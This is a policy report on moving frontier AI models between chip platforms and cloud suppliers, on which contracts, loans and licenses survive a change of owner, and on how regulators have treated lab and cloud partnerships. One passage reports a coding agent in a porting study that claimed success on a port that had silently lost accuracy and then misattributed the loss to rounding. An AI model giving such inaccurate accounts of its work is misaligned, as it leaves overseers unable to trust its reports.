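Porting a model means changing its software to run on another kind of chip. The quickest changes are to lines that name the old chip. Many researchers write models in PyTorch, a free programming tool, and their programs often call Nvidia's software directly. In October 2026 Google and Meta released TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch programs run on TPUs. An example in the paper *TorchTPU* (2026) changes only two lines, one that names the chip and one that names the software connecting the chips.

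Kernels take more work to move. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, directly on the chip. Labs write their own for speed and fit them to one chip's memory, so engineers have to rewrite and tune the important ones for each new chip. The new chip's software may also store the model differently. In *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU*, Kishnani, Goel and colleagues (2026) moved the training of Gemma, an open Google model with 31 billion weights, from GPUs to TPUs. The TPU version stored two sets of weights in a single block, while the GPU version stored them separately, so they had to write their own program to convert the trained model back.

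Next, a compiler translates the model's code into instructions for the chip. XLA, the compiler for TPUs, plans a whole training step in advance. This took three to eight minutes for Gemma, and the chips could then reuse the plan. But XLA has to make a new plan whenever the size of the data changes, for example when a batch contains longer texts. A ported program can therefore give correct results and still run tens of times more slowly than it should. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) had an AI agent port ten small research projects from GPUs to TPUs. They traced 13 failed attempts to repeated compiling and similar delays, and none of the 13 produced an error message.

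A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers also have to divide it among several. The best division depends on the chips' memory and network, and the model's design limits the choice. In ten of Gemma's 60 layers, one component consists of four parts called key-value heads. The TPU software could divide these layers among four chips but not eight, because each of the eight would have received half a head.

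Finally, chips round numbers, so the result of a sum depends on the order in which they add. A chip that keeps only three digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Two kinds of chip that add in different orders will therefore give slightly different results, even if both work perfectly. TPUs can multiply more precisely, but this takes roughly three or six times as much computation, depending on the setting.

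### Checking that the new version matches

Because an exact match is impossible, engineers have to decide which differences are harmless. In *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), from China Telecom and Huawei, describe how they compare training on two kinds of chip:

1. Give both versions the same starting weights, data and settings.
2. Train a tiny model on a single device and compare the results before and after the first update.
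3. Add devices and enlarge the model until the results diverge.
4. Compare the intermediate numbers at that point to find the cause.

Before one training run on thousands of devices, the researchers found that the two versions agreed until the first update and then drifted apart. The cause was a difference in how the two software systems applied weight decay, a routine step that shrinks the weights slightly during training. The same group trained a model with 1.1 trillion parameters on 8,192 Huawei devices, so very large training runs do not require Nvidia's chips.

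After careful work, training results can differ very little between types of GPU. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) compares training of the language model Ling-flash-2.0 on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs and on other GPUs. The average difference in loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, stayed within one-thousandth.

Tests on one chip can miss faults that appear only on several. A project that Sun and colleagues ported reached 86.53% accuracy on a GPU and 86.54% on one TPU chip, but only 84.89% on four TPU chips. The program finished without an error, and the agent reported success.

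The four-chip run probably lost accuracy because it did two steps in a different order. Each training update follows a gradient, which indicates how to change the weights, and the program limits the gradient's size to 1. On the GPU, the program combined the gradients from all 32 examples before applying the limit. On four TPU chips, each chip applied the limit to the gradient from its own eight examples, and the program then averaged the results. If the chips' gradients were 4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, all in the same direction, the GPU would average them to 1.375 and cut that to 1. The TPUs would cut the 4 to 1 first and get an average of 0.625. When the researchers asked the agent to explain the lost accuracy, it attributed the loss to the TPU's rounding, but the single-chip run, with the same rounding, had matched the GPU.

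Comparing chips fairly is also hard. Kishnani and colleagues trained Gemma for $56 on TPUs and $119 on GPUs, using settings they call identical. The TPU-trained model solved about 64% of test problems on a single try, and the GPU-trained model solved about 70%. However, the TPU program calculated its loss only on the answers, while the GPU program also used the questions, so the TPU-trained model's lower score may have nothing to do with the chips.

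### Why serving moves more easily than training

Serving a finished model is easier to move to new chips than training one. Serving only involves calculating answers, while training also involves working backward through the model and updating its weights. Each copy of a served model runs on a fairly small group of chips, so a lab can put one copy on new chips, send it 1% of requests and compare its answers with those from the old chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips contribute to the same update, and any mistake becomes part of the weights. To train Gemma on TPUs, Kishnani and colleagues had to change how their program loaded data, divided the model and saved its progress. To serve it, they mainly had to install a ready-made package on the right version of the system software.

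The two tasks overlap in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The machines that produce the answers and those that train the model should give the same probability to the same text. *RLAX* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning with TPUs, describes how their probabilities differ even when both use TPUs, because they divide the model differently and calculate in a different order. Moving only the answering to new chips would add another source of disagreement.

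### Anthropic and OpenAI on several platforms

Serving one model on several kinds of chip can still go wrong. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic, which was serving Claude on Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, later found three overlapping faults, as described in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025):

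- A routing error affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, on August 31.
- A wrong setting on TPU servers corrupted some answers from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 on August 25–28 and from Sonnet 4 until September 2.
- A hidden bug in the TPU compiler affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The routing error wasn't tied to a particular chip, so only two of the three faults are evidence about porting. But the mix of platforms made all three harder to find, because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms despite Anthropic's strict standards for keeping the versions equivalent. Every later change to the serving software needs testing on every platform, so a lab that supports several chips has extra work long after the first port. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered publicly whether the flexibility was worth it.

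By November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 relied mostly on TPUs and Trainium for training and serving, according to *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025). Anthropic has since added AMD's GPUs. In October 2026, it told investors that its software for distributing work among four chip families took "years of significant investment to build", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

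Expanding beyond Azure has so far required less porting than one might expect from OpenAI's number of suppliers. Oracle's site in Abilene uses Nvidia chips, which OpenAI had already used on Azure, so moving work there mostly meant adapting to another company's network and storage. OpenAI's commitment to six gigawatts of AMD chips is a bigger technical change, because OpenAI has to port its CUDA code to them.

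### How long does a port take?

There is little public evidence on how long a frontier lab needs to move to other machines. OpenAI's move to Azure apparently took more than 17 months. *Lessons from Two Years of TPU Training in Academia* calls rewriting a complex program for Google's JAX library "a months-long endeavor". The academic team avoided the rewrite by staying with PyTorch. Google has thousands of models in TensorFlow, its older tool, and Google Cloud estimates that moving so many to JAX by hand would take hundreds or even thousands of engineer-years.

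AI agents are making this work much faster. Google's agents moved models to JAX 6.4 to 8 times as fast as people did, according to a paper that Sun and colleagues cite. In Sun and colleagues' own study, Claude Code needed a median of 1.9 hours and $9.74 of model use per project, and eight of the ten ports preserved the original result. However, 53 of 70 attempts failed along the way, about half of them without an error message, and people had to step in an average of 2.4 times per project. Sun and colleagues warn that larger models and production code may behave differently. A frontier lab's code is harder to port than these projects, but the lab also has expert engineers and unreleased models to work on it.

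When a frontier lab moves, the engineering must cost less than the hardware, although Sun and colleagues also quote a field study of Huawei's chips which concluded that engineering costs more. Paying 1,000 engineers $1 million each to work on the port for a year would cost $1 billion, about 3% of the $34.5 billion in loans for AI XPV's TPU racks.

### Copying the files and replacing the machines

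Suppose a lab wants to move a trillion-parameter model and five petabytes of data over a connection that sustains 100 gigabits per second. To continue an unfinished training run, it also needs a checkpoint, a saved state that includes extra numbers for each weight. At 16 bytes per weight, the checkpoint is 16 terabytes. The lab then needs one gigawatt of accelerators to replace those it leaves behind.

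| Task | Assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | 2 terabytes | Under 3 minutes |
| Copy the checkpoint | 16 terabytes | 21 minutes |
| Copy the data | 5 petabytes | 4.6 days |
| Port the training software | New kind of chip, with help from AI agents | 3 to 12 months (a guess) |
| Get a gigawatt from a supplier that is already building | Same pace as Amazon's 2026 expansion for Anthropic | About 8 months |
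| Get a gigawatt at new sites | One year for chips, three for a grid connection, both started at once | About 3 years |

Amazon's expansion is a favorable case because the company already had sites under way. When Anthropic announced the expansion in April 2026, it expected nearly one gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity by the end of the year, with some of the Trainium2 chips due before July.

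The connection speed hardly matters. At a tenth of the speed, copying the data would take 46 days, and the lab could instead truck the data on 250 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. Copying would take as long as the eight-month expansion only if the connection were slower than two gigabits per second.

Getting the machines is therefore the bottleneck for a lab that already supports the new chips, as Anthropic often would. A lab that has to learn a new chip could need as long to port its software as the quickest delivery takes. But its engineers can start on a small number of the new chips while they wait for the rest, so if the machines need new sites, the lab would probably finish the port long before the power arrived.

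### Portable and still unable to leave

A gigawatt can power hundreds of thousands of chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts SpaceX's first Colossus site at more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts, or roughly 730,000 GPUs per gigawatt. Newer chips draw more power each, so a new site would have fewer per gigawatt, but no cloud company is likely to leave hundreds of thousands of them idle. Even small orders can be hard to fill. When Kishnani and colleagues wanted eight TPU chips of a recent type, they found only one Google Cloud zone in the world with any available.

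Anthropic is probably the easiest large lab to move, but it still could not easily drop a supplier. It said in April that growing demand had strained its infrastructure and made Claude less reliable at peak hours. Its software could move work from Google's chips to Amazon's, but only if Amazon had free machines. Anthropic found spare capacity at SpaceX, but a joint project could not count on another company having built more than it needs.

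A joint project could stop serving customers to free up machines, an option that a commercial lab doesn't have. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. If Anthropic rented three gigawatts in equal parts from three suppliers, and its power use was divided in the same way as its spending, ending all sales would free slightly less than one gigawatt. That would be almost enough to leave one supplier without finding new machines, but Anthropic would lose the revenue that pays for the other two.

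A lab that leaves a data center leaves its machines behind, so governments could also arrange a swap. They could move Microsoft's other customers into Anthropic's old space at Amazon and give Anthropic the machines those customers had used. But many of those customers would be moving from Nvidia's chips to Amazon's Trainium chips and would have to port their software first. The governments would need authority over all these companies as well as the lab.

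## Which contracts and rights survive a change of owner?

Most of a lab's contracts survive if a joint project buys its shares. If the project buys only the lab's models, code and other assets, many contracts stay with the original company unless the other party agrees to a transfer. A license to the lab's models usually survives either way.

### Shares or assets

After a share purchase, the company has a new owner but is the same legal entity, so it keeps its contracts, debts and employees. In an asset purchase, the buyer chooses which of the company's property to buy, and the company continues to exist without it. The buyer can ask for contracts too, but transferring a large commercial contract usually requires the other party's consent.

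OpenAI, for example, rents GPUs from CoreWeave under a *Master Services Agreement*. The customer is a subsidiary named OpenAI OpCo, which may not transfer its rights to a third party unless the agreement expressly permits it. If a joint project bought OpenAI's shares, OpenAI OpCo would still be the customer. If the project bought only the weights and code, it would probably need CoreWeave's consent to run them on the same machines.

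A share purchase could give the project more uses for the machines OpenAI rents from CoreWeave. OpenAI may use them for its own business and that of its affiliates, meaning any company that controls more than half of its votes or has the same controlling owner. If the project controlled both OpenAI and Anthropic, it could apparently run Claude on those machines.

Some contracts have a change-of-control clause, which gives the other party rights, such as termination or early repayment, when the company gets a new owner. Even without one, the form of the purchase can matter. Buyers often merge a new subsidiary into the company they are acquiring, which survives the merger. A Delaware court held in 2013, in Meso Scale Diagnostics v. Roche, that such a merger generally does not transfer the company's contracts. A federal court in California reached the opposite result in 1991 for a software license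 from Oracle. Anyone planning a separation would therefore have to check which law governs each of the lab's licenses from other companies.

Shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts, so a project could in principle buy a lab and let it default on unwanted contracts. But the weights belong to the lab, and its creditors could then force the lab to sell them to the highest bidder. If the project first moved the weights out of the lab without paying a fair price, a court could reverse the transfer.

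Buying shares does not always bring control either. At Anthropic, a project would also need the special voting shares held by the founders and the trust, or a law that overrode them.

Governments could also pass laws cancelling contracts, but they would normally owe compensation, so the contracts would still affect the cost of a takeover.

### Contracts for computing

Take-or-pay commitments normally continue after a share purchase. After an asset purchase, the old company would still owe the money, and its suppliers could claim it from the price the project paid for the assets. The suppliers could also refuse to serve the project, which would then have nowhere to run the model.

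A supplier that disliked the new owner could not necessarily cut off a lab it already served. CoreWeave, for example, may suspend OpenAI's service only on grounds set out in their contract, which include a legal order, a binding demand from a regulator, an agreed outage and an event outside CoreWeave's control. In those four cases OpenAI pays nothing for the time lost, unless its own breach was the sole cause of the order or demand. A government with authority over CoreWeave could therefore use such an order or demand to stop OpenAI's work on CoreWeave's machines, whoever owned OpenAI. In a joint project, the country that hosted the machines would keep that power unless it agreed to give it up.

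Lenders may also have to approve changes to a contract. CoreWeave transferred part of its OpenAI contract to a subsidiary that borrows money, according to a loan agreement published by Boardroom Alpha. The subsidiary presumably needs OpenAI's payments to repay its loans, so its lenders would have a reason to oppose a cheaper or shorter contract.

Other contracts have not been published at all. Anthropic also rents machines from CoreWeave, in a deal reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors did not find the contract in any of CoreWeave's securities filings. A project could learn whether it has a change-of-control clause only by asking the companies or ordering them to disclose the terms.

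### Loans, notes and leases

Lenders often have the right to be repaid when a borrower gets a new owner. Bank loans commonly treat a change of control as a default. Corporate bonds often let their holders sell them back to the company at 101% of face value, so a lab with $10 billion of such bonds might have to pay $10.1 billion within weeks. A secured lender can also take and sell the assets pledged as collateral if it isn't repaid.

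AI XPV, a separate company that owns TPU racks Anthropic leases, would remain the borrower if Anthropic were sold. The lease could still protect the lenders, for example by requiring AI XPV's consent to a takeover of Anthropic. Broadcom's lease, which lets Anthropic pay part of the rent with notes, could contain similar protection.

When someone buys a company, the holder of its convertible note can usually take the more valuable of repayment or shares. Amazon's remaining Anthropic notes also protect Amazon if the share price collapses. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the notes convert at about $3.37 a share or at a recent average price, whichever is lower, so Amazon would get more shares if a takeover made the shares nearly worthless.

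### Investors and employees

Rights to receive information or attend board meetings usually end when an investor sells its shares. Promises of future investment can depend on several conditions. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), a contract with OpenAI, covers $35 billion of the $50 billion that Amazon may invest. Amazon doesn't have to pay if OpenAI has signed an agreement to sell the company or is in bankruptcy. The commitment also ends if a separate agreement between OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business ends, so if OpenAI ended that agreement, it would lose the rest of this money that Amazon had not yet paid.

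But Amazon may still buy the shares after OpenAI signs a sale, up to two business days before the sale closes, at a fixed price of about $688 a share. If a project offered $1,000 a share and Amazon had not yet bought any of the remaining 50.9 million shares, Amazon could buy them for $35 billion and sell them to the project days later for $50.9 billion. OpenAI would have the $35 billion in cash, so the project's extra cost would be about $16 billion. If the project offered $500 a share, Amazon could decline to buy.

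Another agreement defines a sale, so it is unclear how these terms would apply if governments took over OpenAI by law. There might be no sale agreement for OpenAI to sign.

Employees of a lab usually receive stock over several years. After a share purchase, the new owner normally replaces the stock they have not yet received with cash or its own stock. It also pays them for the stock they already own, which may make some rich enough to leave. After an asset purchase in the United States, the project would have to offer a new job to each person it wanted to keep. In Britain, the staff of a business normally move to the buyer on their existing terms, though anyone can refuse.

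Anthropic also has a class of employee stock that carries voting rights but no financial rights. According to Rijo, employees lose it if they join a competitor. If a joint project bought Anthropic's assets and hired its staff, those employees might lose their votes, depending on whether the project counted as a competitor.

### Resale agreements

Resale agreements normally continue after a share purchase. For example, OpenAI (2026) announced in February that Amazon had become the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's product for managing teams of AI agents. Amazon might not be able to stop a sale of OpenAI, but it could demand compensation if the new owner let another cloud company distribute Frontier.

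A resale agreement is mainly a promise by the seller, so it generally doesn't bind someone who buys only the models. This makes resale one of the easier ties to end. A project would lose customers and might owe damages, but the reseller would keep no right to the models unless it also had a license.

OpenAI's deal with Amazon shows how the two can overlap. The companies agreed to develop customized models for Amazon's own products. The announcement does not specify whether Amazon may keep those models if the partnership ends. If a project's goal is exclusive possession, that question matters more than who may sell Frontier.

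### Why licenses are the hardest to undo

A license usually survives the sale of the licensed property. Under US law, the buyer of a patent is bound by its existing licenses, and the buyer of a copyright is bound by those that are in writing and signed. Much of a frontier model's value comes from trade secrets. The rules for these are less clear, but a buyer that knew about a license would have difficulty ignoring it.

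Microsoft's license, which runs through 2032, is no longer exclusive, so it would not stop a project from giving other companies the same rights. US courts generally do not let a company transfer a non-exclusive patent or copyright license without the consent of the patent or copyright owner, so Microsoft probably could not transfer its license to another company unless the contract allows it.

The larger problem is that a licensee may already have the technology. A project could buy back Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's weights, but any copy that Microsoft failed to delete would still work.

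CoreWeave's position is different, even though OpenAI's models may also be on its machines. OpenAI owns everything it stores there. With narrow exceptions, some of them blacked out, CoreWeave may not open, copy or study the data, and it has agreed to keep none of it. A host that obeys these terms has no knowledge of the model to take away, whereas a licensee's engineers may have spent years running and improving it.

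### What if the lab goes bankrupt?

A bankrupt company can reject many of its unfinished contracts, but US law makes an exception for licenses. In 1985 a federal appeals court let a bankrupt company cancel a license to its metal-coating process, and the licensee, Lubrizol, had to stop using it. Congress reversed that rule in 1988 by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code, after lobbying that came mainly from the computer industry, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

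If a bankrupt owner rejects a license, the licensee can either treat the license as over and claim damages or keep its rights. According to Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor’s Bankruptcy* (2009), a licensee that keeps its rights must go on paying any royalties. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share, so keeping its license might cost it nothing.

The licensee's rights cover any "embodiment" of the technology (Skadden, 2010), which probably includes a file of model weights. They also include any exclusivity. But the licensee generally can't make the bankrupt company do anything else it promised (statute reproduced in Cooley, *Section 365(n) of the United States Bankruptcy Code*, 2008). If OpenAI went bankrupt, for example, Microsoft could keep running a model but could not demand help from OpenAI's engineers.

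I expect section 365(n) would cover model weights, but this is not certain. The 1988 act (official text on GovInfo) protects trade secrets and copyrighted works only so far as other laws protect them. Copyright in weights is doubtful because a computer calculates them, but they are very likely trade secrets as long as the lab and its licensees keep them secret.

The law also requires the contract to be "executory". Most courts take this to mean that both sides still have duties to perform, according to the law firm Fish & Richardson. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI probably qualifies, because each company has continuing obligations to the other.

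Bankruptcy would restrict Microsoft more than an ordinary takeover. FindLaw's *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use* explains that a licensee gets no rights in technology the owner creates after the case begins. If OpenAI went bankrupt in January 2028 and rejected the license, Microsoft could keep the models that existed then but not later ones. If a joint project bought OpenAI's shares on the same day instead, Microsoft would keep its right to the models OpenAI released until the end of 2032.

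A project could not easily use this on purpose. Courts can dismiss a bankruptcy case if the company is not in real financial trouble, as a federal appeals court did in 2023 with a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. The project would also have to outbid everyone else for the weights. The models Microsoft kept would be the most advanced at the time, so the project would have no lead for the first months.

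### Ending a license in practice

The cleanest solution is a negotiated release, in which the licensee gives up its rights for a price. Microsoft has already traded away its exclusivity, so it may be willing to sell other rights. But a release for a joint project would have to go much further and cover the licensee's subsidiaries and contractors, as well as any new models the licensee had built with the lab's technology.

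A licensee might accept losing its rights more readily if they ended one at a time. The October 2025 terms between Microsoft and OpenAI worked this way, with rights to research methods ending by 2030 and rights to models in 2032. Lockwood found that the companies' announcement did not clearly distinguish the two kinds of rights, and a dispute over the distinction could decide who gets an unreleased model. A project would want the licensee's access to new models to end on the first day. The licensee could keep the old ones for perhaps 18 months while it moved its customers.

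During that period the companies would need a transitional services agreement, under which a former parent or partner keeps supplying a separated business for a limited time. If DeepMind left Alphabet, Google could supply TPUs and storage while DeepMind answered requests from Google's products. These agreements normally list each service with a price and an end date, and the price often rises if the buyer uses the service past that date. Google would be supplying a lab it competed with, so DeepMind would need at least the limits on access that OpenAI has with CoreWeave.

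People who have seen the secrets are harder to deal with than files. The companies can list these people, move them to unrelated work and pay them to wait before joining a competing team. Courts can help when someone has taken documents. In 2017 a US judge ordered Uber to keep an engineer away from its laser-sensor work after he had downloaded about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving car project, later named Waymo. The judge also ordered Uber to return the files and account for who had seen them. Waymo had a record of the downloads, but there is no such record when a researcher remembers how a lab fixed an unstable training run.

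Deleting the weights under an independent audit could work like this:

1. The licensee lists every copy of the weights, including backups, test versions and models it has adjusted or trained with their help.
2. It stops all use and deletes the copies, or destroys the only encryption keys that can open them.
3. Auditors compare the list with storage records, network logs and the machines themselves.
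4. Senior managers certify the result and accept penalties if it is false.
5. The auditors can return without notice for several years.

The audit can prove that particular copies of the weights are gone, but it cannot prove that no other copy exists. If auditors checked 95% of a company's drives at random, they would miss a single forgotten copy 5% of the time. Someone who wanted to keep the weights would probably hide them outside the data center, where even a complete search of the data center would miss them.

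Certificates of destruction are weak evidence on their own. Facebook obtained written assurances that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica and others had destroyed data about its users, but in 2018 journalists reported that copies still existed. Audits work better if the companies prepare for them years earlier, for example by keeping the weights encrypted at all times and letting a third party control the keys. A project that waited until the takeover would have to rely on whatever records the licensee had kept.

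### An invented lab

Suppose a joint project wants to take over Larkfield, an imaginary American lab. Larkfield owes $45 billion under a take-or-pay cloud contract and $10 billion under a chip lease. It also has a $3 billion bank loan and $4 billion of convertible notes. An investor has promised another $8 billion, and the lab's cloud company has a non-exclusive license to all models Larkfield releases through 2031.

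| Contract | Important term | If the project buys the shares | If the project buys the assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud contract, $45 billion | No transfer without consent; no change-of-control clause | Continues | Needs consent |
| Smaller computing contract | Either side can leave with 90 days' notice; no transfer without consent | Continues until someone gives notice | Needs consent |
| Chip lease, $10 billion | Owner of the chips must approve a takeover or transfer | Needs consent; otherwise due at once | Needs consent |
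| Bank loan, $3 billion | Repayment after a takeover or a sale of the business | Due at once | Due at once |
| Convertible notes, $4 billion | Holder can choose repayment or shares after either kind of sale | Due at once, unless the holder takes shares | Due at once, unless the holder takes shares |
| Promised investment, $8 billion | Investor can withdraw once Larkfield signs a sale | Ends | Ends |
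| Investor's right to information | Lasts as long as it owns shares | Ends | Continues, but only for the old company |
| License to released models | Runs through 2031 | Continues, including for new models | Continues for existing models; unclear for later ones |
| Exclusive resale agreement | No transfer without consent | Continues | Needs consent |
| Employees' unearned stock | Buyer of the company must replace it | Continues in a new form | Ends; the project makes new offers |

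If the project bought the shares, it would need $7 billion to repay the bank and the noteholder, and another $10 billion if the owner of the chips refused consent. It would also have to replace the $8 billion investment. The project should therefore have about $25 billion available on the day of the takeover, in addition to the price of the shares. The $45 billion for the cloud contract would come due over several years, and the project would get computing in return.

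If a buyer purchased only Larkfield's assets, it could avoid taking on the cloud contract, but it would then need other machines. Larkfield's lenders and suppliers would claim what they were owed from the sale price, so the shareholders would probably demand a higher price. The cloud company could also keep Larkfield's existing models, and it would have spare machines that Larkfield had just stopped using.

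The share purchase is probably better for a project that needs the machines immediately, but the project should make it conditional on the cloud company giving up its license. Otherwise, once the governments had bought Larkfield, the cloud company could ask for far more, knowing that they could not get exclusive possession unless it gave up the license.

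## What have governments done about these ties so far?

No government has yet forced a frontier lab and a cloud company to separate. Between 2023 and 2025, competition agencies in the United States, Britain, Germany and the European Union looked into the partnerships. The US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic, then withdrew the request. In 2026 the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, tried to stop all its contractors, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, from doing business with Anthropic.

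### How much influence counts as control?

An agency can usually review a partnership as a merger only if one company has gained some degree of control over the other. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined this question in detail in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). British law recognizes three levels:

- Material influence is the ability to affect a company's commercial policy, for example by vetoing some of its plans.
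- De facto control is the ability to determine that policy without holding a majority of the votes.
- A controlling interest is outright legal control.

Under UK law, an investor that moves up a level of control creates a new merger, even if it buys no shares. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can then act if the target has enough sales in the UK or if the two companies together supply at least 25% of some product there. It normally has four months to act after the change happens or becomes public.

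The CMA began looking at Microsoft and OpenAI on December 8, 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, so the CMA considered whether that influence had since increased to de facto control. It examined Microsoft's investment, supply of computing and license as possible sources of control.

Microsoft had few formal rights as an investor, but the CMA found that it had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence". The CMA concluded that Microsoft influenced the outcome of OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023 but did not drive it. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but the company had almost no direct contact with the board, and OpenAI's staff and executives also applied pressure.

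The CMA concluded that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI over computing. Microsoft's position had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with companies that used other clouds. The license and related consent rights gave Microsoft further influence. In early 2023, for example, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration never happened, and the public version of the decision does not give the reason. OpenAI did make a deal with Apple, which Microsoft seems to have accepted.

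OpenAI changed its account during the CMA's inquiry. It first said that Microsoft had neither material influence over it nor control of it. In September 2024 it named five critical inputs that potentially gave Microsoft leverage over it, and supplied examples of Microsoft using that leverage. OpenAI had an interest in saying this, because it was planning a restructuring in which Microsoft's rights would matter. But Microsoft's internal documents, which the CMA also had, supported much of the new account.

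In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. OpenAI had found other investors and suppliers, and had sometimes acted against Microsoft's interests. Because Microsoft had not gained control, the CMA had no power to review the partnership. The deadline for reviewing the influence Microsoft gained in 2019 had passed. The CMA had not thought that deal worth investigating in 2019 because OpenAI sold nothing in Britain then.

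Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity six weeks before the CMA's decision, and the CMA put particular weight on this change. The inquiry may have encouraged Microsoft to loosen its terms, though OpenAI's need for more computing capacity is enough to explain it. Microsoft gave up more exclusivity in October 2025 and April 2026, so it would now be harder to argue that it controls OpenAI.

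### The other European decisions

The CMA also examined Anthropic's two main cloud investors. In November 2024 it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. It had closed the Amazon case two months earlier without deciding whether Amazon had influence, because the deal was too small to review. Anthropic's British sales did not exceed £70 million, and the two companies did not meet the 25% test. Anthropic has grown so much since then that a new increase in Amazon's influence, such as a board seat, would probably no longer escape review because of size.

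| Agency | Partnership | Date | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Federal Cartel Office | Microsoft and OpenAI | November 2023 | OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany when Microsoft first invested |
| European Commission | Microsoft and OpenAI | June 2024 | Microsoft had not gained lasting control |
| CMA | Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's British business was too small |
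| CMA | Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had no material influence |
| CMA | Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft's influence dated from 2019 and had not become control |

The European Commission applied a stricter test than Britain did, because EU merger law requires lasting decisive influence. After it finished considering whether the merger rules applied, the Commission asked Microsoft and OpenAI about their exclusivity clauses under the separate rules on anticompetitive agreements. The companies have since dropped most of those clauses.

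Regulators can find it easier to review a company's hiring of a lab's staff than its supply of computers to the lab. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the employees of Inflection AI, a smaller lab, and obtained a license to its models. The CMA treated this as a merger but found no harm to competition and allowed it. So the CMA could probably review Microsoft's offer if a joint project took over OpenAI and Microsoft again offered jobs to OpenAI's whole staff.

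### The American study

The FTC used its power under section 6(b) of the FTC Act to demand information for research. Its staff said their January 2025 report was not a formal legal or economic analysis and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. A separation order would have required a separate case, with evidence that a particular partnership harmed competition.

The staff listed three risks to watch. The partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, raise the cost of changing cloud companies, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners. The staff also noted that the agreements did not rule out a cloud company later buying its partner outright.

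Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in a press release that such partnerships can "create lock-in". She left office within days. Her successor, Andrew Ferguson, had supported part of the report and dissented from the rest in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs expected the new leadership to examine the AI sector more closely. According to 2025 press reports, Ferguson was continuing a broad investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud and AI businesses. But the study seems to have led to no order against any of the five companies, and Amazon and Google have since bought more of Anthropic.

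American law also makes non-voting investments easy to miss. Companies must notify the government before large purchases of voting shares, but generally not before buying non-voting stock or lending money through convertible notes. Antitrust agencies can still sue over such an investment if it may substantially reduce competition, but they would have to act on their own initiative, perhaps after the money had changed hands.

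### The one proposed sale

The Justice Department came closest to a separation in its internet search case against Google, where it also sought the sale of Chrome. In November 2024 it proposed that Google give up its stakes in companies whose AI products might compete with search, which would have included Anthropic. The department feared that Google could use such investments to weaken the products most likely to replace its search engine.

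Anthropic opposed making Google sell its stake, telling the court in February 2025 that a forced sale would lower Anthropic's value and make it harder to raise money. A buyer who knows that Google has to sell by a fixed date can offer less, and investors may then hesitate to pay more for new shares. This could have weakened Anthropic, one of the companies the remedy was meant to protect.

The department dropped the demand in March 2025, saying the evidence had shown a risk of unintended consequences in a changing field. It asked instead that Google notify the government before making new AI investments. Judge Mehta's ruling that September left Google's stake in place but barred the company from making exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app, as well as for search.

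Delay has made a sale far more expensive. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, which made Google's stake of about 14% worth roughly $9 billion. A similar stake was worth $147 billion when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. The proposal did not cover Google's supply of chips to Anthropic.

### The Department of War against Anthropic

The government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic began over what the military could do with Claude. The main public record is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, mostly through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department asked for a new contract that would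 allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats were contradictory because Hegseth would be labeling Anthropic too dangerous to use while insisting that the military could not do without it. Judge Rita Lin later cited this contradiction as evidence that the department did not really fear sabotage.

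Anthropic refused again, and the government took several steps that differed greatly in reach:

| Step | What it covered | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's post, February 27 | All federal agencies' use of Anthropic's technology | Lin ruled against the agencies that had carried it out |
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | "Any commercial activity" between military contractors and Anthropic | Unlawful; the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
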